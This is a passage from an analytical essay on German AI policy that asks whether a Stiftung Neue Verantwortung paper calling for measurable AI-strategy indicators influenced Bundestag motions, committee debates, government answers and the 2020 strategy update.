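The second dissent concerns the summary's chapter on people and society and the media group's recommendations on media markets. A likely target is the digital tax on large platforms. In September 2020 the media group had called such a tax sensible "where appropriate", while the final summary called it a useful instrument. The same eight members of parliament signed this dissent, but only four experts did. The three whose names are missing, Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, were the CDU/CSU experts in the media group. Perhaps they stood by the text because they had helped to negotiate it.

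Die Linke's dissent is about the chapter on business and work. Petra Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo signed it, but Zweig did not. Sitte also abstained, and the Berlin weekly Jungle World quoted her reasons: Germany was defining its development only in competition with the US and China, and it was wrong to focus purely on the country's position as a business location. Her objection would also apply to much of what SNV wrote in 2018, and to the slides, where Heumann wanted a clearer picture of each country's standing as a location for AI.

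In all three cases, at least one expert did not sign with the parliamentary group that brought them to the commission. A dissent from the Greens would therefore be evidence of Heumann's opinion only if he signed it himself. The summary does not list who signed the remaining dissents, so his absence from these three does not mean that he agreed with the rest of the report.

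## How far did these ideas reach parliament and government?

The demand for measurable goals reached the Bundestag within six weeks of Heumann and Zahn's paper, and one opposition motion cited SNV. The governing parties voted against the motion in committee. The government later published figures on its AI policy, but it had not set targets for most of them.

### Two motions of 6 November 2018

The Greens had brought Heumann to the commission, but the motion that cites SNV came from the FDP. In *Strategie der Bundesregierung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz erfolgsorientiert ausrichten*, Brandenburg, Sattelberger and colleagues (2018) called on the government to develop a way of measuring success along the lines SNV had proposed, and linked to Heumann and Zahn's paper in the demand itself. One of the signatories, Daniela Kluckert, later chaired the commission's project group on mobility.

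The motion does not explain the scheme. It mentions neither an independent institute nor the need to define AI first, although its preamble says there is rarely a clear line between AI and other software. It also calls for more AI professors.

Several of its other demands resemble SNV's outline of May 2018: state-funded laboratories where smaller companies can try out AI cheaply, venture capital from public funds, better conditions for data pools, and AI that needs little data. The FDP did not credit SNV with any of these, but four resemblances in a text that links to an SNV paper make it likely that the drafters had read the outline too. The calls for less bureaucracy, easier patents and a digital ministry have no parallel in the outline.

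The CDU/CSU gave another explanation in committee, saying that the FDP had taken many aspects of the motion from the government's AI strategy. But the motion is dated 6 November, and the government presented the strategy on 15 November. The FDP could have used the key points the government had published in July, and the government could have used SNV's outline for those, but similarities between the texts don't prove copying.

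The Greens' motion has the same date. Christmann, Janecek and colleagues (2018), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, demanded measurable indicators of success in the last of their many points, but did not cite SNV. All four Green members of parliament on the commission signed the motion. They wanted research institutes modelled on Toronto's Vector Institute, which SNV had used to show how little Germany was spending. They also wanted a review of how synthetic data could help research, the subject of another SNV paper. But the Vector Institute was well known anyway, and for the €100 million they wanted in 2019 they referred to ELLIS and CLAIRE, two initiatives by European researchers. Heumann had been on the commission with the four signatories for almost six weeks by then. He may have talked to them about indicators, a conversation the motion's references would not show.

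### The committee meeting of 12 December

The research committee discussed both motions, along with one from the AfD, on 12 December 2018. Its report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019), summarises what each parliamentary group said. The FDP argued that the government needed key performance indicators so it could correct its course. It also asked why Germany had not analysed its strengths and weaknesses as Finland had. That analysis was one of the things Heumann liked about the Finnish strategy in his slides.

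The SPD made the most serious objection. It thought wanting to make a strategy measurable was justified, but said that this would then apply to all areas of research. It asked whether anyone wanted that, or whether it could apply only to the transfer of research into business. The worry is reasonable for basic research, where results may take decades to show, but less convincing for the strategy as a whole. The strategy also promised new professorships and advice for companies, which the government could count without judging any scientist's work.

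The CDU/CSU accused the FDP of thinking too small on some questions. It said the strategy would develop further, and that a study by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung had found that the German strategy pointed the way. When the AfD read the foundation's findings differently, the CDU/CSU clarified that it meant a study from September 2018. That study was published before the strategy, so it could have praised the government's key points but not the strategy itself.

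At the same meeting, the SPD questioned whether Silicon Valley could be a model for Germany, and recalled that Heumann had reminded the commission that AI research in the US also serves military and security purposes. The party then voted against the motion that cited his paper. The reminder fits his slides and supports an early date for them, since he had evidently made the point by 12 December. It also shows that members remembered what he said and used it elsewhere in parliament.

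The committee recommended that the Bundestag reject both motions. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and Die Linke voted against the FDP's motion. The Greens abstained because they found it too imprecise in places, for example in its warning against bureaucracy. The FDP abstained on the Greens' motion, which it thought gave the state too large a role. The FDP and the Greens both wanted indicators, but neither voted for the other's motion. Each motion contained many proposals, so the votes are weak evidence of what the committee thought of indicators alone.

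### What the government counted

The strategy did contain numbers, including promises of €3 billion by 2025, at least 100 new professorships, and at least 12 research centres and application hubs. The government also planned 50 flagship projects for the environment and at least 1,000 contacts a year between "AI trainers" and companies. In Heumann and Zahn's terms, these are mostly inputs or activities. The government could deliver all of them and still not know whether it had met its goal of making Germany the leading location for AI.

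The Greens and the SPD disagreed even about how much money the government was providing for AI in 2019. The Greens said it was only €50 million, and the SPD replied that it was €142.2 million. Both figures came from the same budget, but the Greens counted only the additional money, while the SPD included what the ministries had already set aside for AI.

The Greens followed up with 72 written questions, which the federal government answered on 1 February 2019 (Bundesregierung 2019). In the preamble, the Greens complained that the strategy lacked goals with dates and indicators, and warned against repeating the mistakes of the Digital Agenda. Heumann and Zahn had also used the Digital Agenda as an example of a vague strategy. The Greens asked why the government had set no target for doctoral and postdoctoral posts, as Britain had. The British target was one of the few numerical targets Heumann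 and Zahn had found anywhere, but the Greens could have taken it directly from the British strategy, and they again did not cite SNV. The government announced a programme for young researchers but gave no number.

The government also declined to create a new body to carry out the strategy, or to rank fields of application by priority. It argued that AI was developing so fast that predictions about particular fields were very uncertain, and that setting priorities would only narrow its options. SNV had made a similar argument about research methods in its outline. On this point, SNV was closer to the government than to the parliamentary group that had chosen Heumann.

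In the December committee meeting, the government said that the number of publications alone does not show whether research is successful. Seven weeks later, it cited publication figures to defend German research. The Greens had pointed out that very few researchers working in Germany had been selected for the most important AI conferences, and the government answered that 28% of the world's peer-reviewed AI articles came from Europe, against 21% from China and 17% from the US. The government's interim report, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (November 2019), also began its facts and figures with publications. It ranked Germany fifth in the world, behind China, the US, Japan and Britain, and described German researchers as playing in the "Champions League" of AI.

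These are output indicators, so in one respect the government had moved towards what Heumann and Zahn wanted. But it had not committed to them beforehand, so it could pick the ones that made it look good. It could cite Europe's share when asked about Germany, and figures for all articles when asked about the top conferences. This shows why Heumann and Zahn had wanted an independent institute to choose the indicators.

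The professorships show how a number fixed in advance can help. On 15 November 2019, Bitkom (2019) called the implementation of the strategy disappointing and pointed out that only 30 of the 100 promised professorships had even been advertised. The government had named a figure a year earlier, so Bitkom could state the shortfall in one sentence, which it could not have done for the promise to make Germany a leading location for AI.

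The FDP kept asking how the government would evaluate its strategy, as it had announced it would do in 2020. In *Umsetzung der Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz der Bundesregierung*, Brandenburg, Suding and colleagues (2019) asked in January which indicators the government would use, and wrote that without clear criteria the evaluation was an announcement without substance. In December, Brandenburg, Sattelberger and colleagues asked in *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* whether the government had developed any indicators since. They also complained that it had released only €500 million of the €3 billion and had spread it over twelve ministries. Neither set of questions mentions SNV, which the FDP had already named as its source in the motion.

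According to the answer of February 2019, the government's planned AI observatory would study how AI was spreading and how it affected work and society. The monitoring team that Heumann and Zahn had proposed would instead have kept the strategy's definition and indicators up to date.

### No verdict on the commission's first recommendations

Three of the commission's project groups published recommendations in December 2019. In spring 2020 the Greens asked which of these the government considered urgent, which it had started to carry out and which it rejected. They feared a repeat of the Enquete commission on the internet and digital society, whose recommendations, as far as they knew, no government had ever taken up.

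In its answer, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), the Bundesregierung dealt with 25 of the 30 questions together and did not sort the recommendations. It wrote that it neither bases its actions on interim reports nor assesses them in public, because it did not want to pre-empt the final report, the debate in the Bundestag or its own update of the strategy. It said the update would draw on all available reports of relevant commissions.

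This is a fair reason for not commenting on unfinished proposals, but a weaker one for not answering the third question, which asked which existing government projects already did what the groups recommended. The government could have answered that from its own records.

The Greens asked specifically about the business group's proposals on start-ups, data, a "Sustainable AI" brand and an analysis of strengths and weaknesses. They did not ask about the business group's system of goals and monitoring, the recommendation closest to Heumann's paper, although they had brought him to the commission and had demanded indicators in 2018.

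### The update of December 2020 and later

The government had intended to finish the update in the first half of 2020 and had consulted experts by April, but it didn't finish until December, about five weeks after the commission handed over its report. The delay gave the final report a chance to affect the text, though probably a small one. The interim findings had a better chance because they had been public for a year.

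In its updated strategy, the Bundesregierung (2020) described its guiding vision as a European AI ecosystem for innovation that would make European research and business more competitive. "Ecosystem" was SNV's main term in 2018, and the commission's business group also used it. But Heumann and Zahn had already found the idea in the government's key points of July 2018, before the commission first met, so the government did not need to get the word from the commission.

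The OECD reviewed Germany's AI policy in 2024 and reported in a later country chapter that the updated strategy still lacked a detailed roadmap and, with few exceptions, specific targets or indicators. Heumann and Zahn had made much the same criticism of the key points in 2018.

By then the CDU/CSU was in opposition and had changed its view of the strategy. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024) summarises a motion in which the CDU/CSU group complained that the strategy was five years old and no longer met current challenges. The group evidently counted from 2018 and ignored the update. In July 2026 the Greens tabled another motion on AI, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026). It began with the effects of generative and agentic AI on business models, a subject that had hardly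 existed when the commission finished its work.

Bitkom praised the commission's report as a reference work, while Petra Sitte, a member of the commission, objected to the report's focus on international competition. Bitkom's praise does not show that any ministry acted on the report.

### Influence or coincidence?

The FDP's motion is the strongest case for SNV's influence, because it names the paper and followed it closely. Even so, the FDP may have already wanted performance indicators and cited SNV as an authority, rather than getting the idea from SNV. If the FDP had already asked for indicators in a text on AI from before 26 September 2018, SNV probably supplied little more than a reference.

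It is harder to tell whether the Greens took their ideas from SNV or developed them independently. Christmann criticised the government's lack of concrete plans in June 2018, after SNV's outline had called for measurable benchmarks but before Heumann and Zahn's paper appeared, so the dates fit either explanation. Drafts of the motion or messages between Heumann and the Green members would be much better evidence.

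Tracing the origin of the business group's monitoring system would require the minutes or successive drafts, to see who proposed the sentence on qualitative and quantitative indicators and what they cited. Other think tanks besides SNV were also comparing countries. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Vergleich nationaler Strategien zur Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018) appeared only two months after Heumann and Zahn's paper, and the foundation, which is close to the CDU, had an easier route to the largest governing party.

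The 2020 update had even more possible sources. The Data Ethics Commission had reported in 2019, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI had made its own recommendations, and the European Commission had published a white paper in February 2020. A general demand that the update shares with all of them doesn't show that the Enquete commission had any influence. An unusual proposal that the update shares only with the Enquete report would be better evidence, especially if it was missing from the government's drafts before 28 October and added afterwards.

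Lists of the experts whom the ministries consulted would also help, though only to a point, because meeting with a ministry shows that someone had access but not that they persuaded anyone. When the Greens asked who had advised the government on the strategy, the government replied in February 2019 by referring to expert hearings and an online consultation, without naming anyone. Die Linke also asked about lobbying, as recorded in the Bundesregierung's *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie*.

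The call for measurable goals, the least original part of Heumann and Zahn's paper, appears in the FDP's motion, the Greens' motion and both groups' later questions. Neither the motions nor the questions spell out the paper's more unusual ideas, which were to define AI before counting anything and to have an independent institute do the measuring. The FDP may have meant to include these ideas through its link to the paper, but a minister who read only the motion would not have learned of them.
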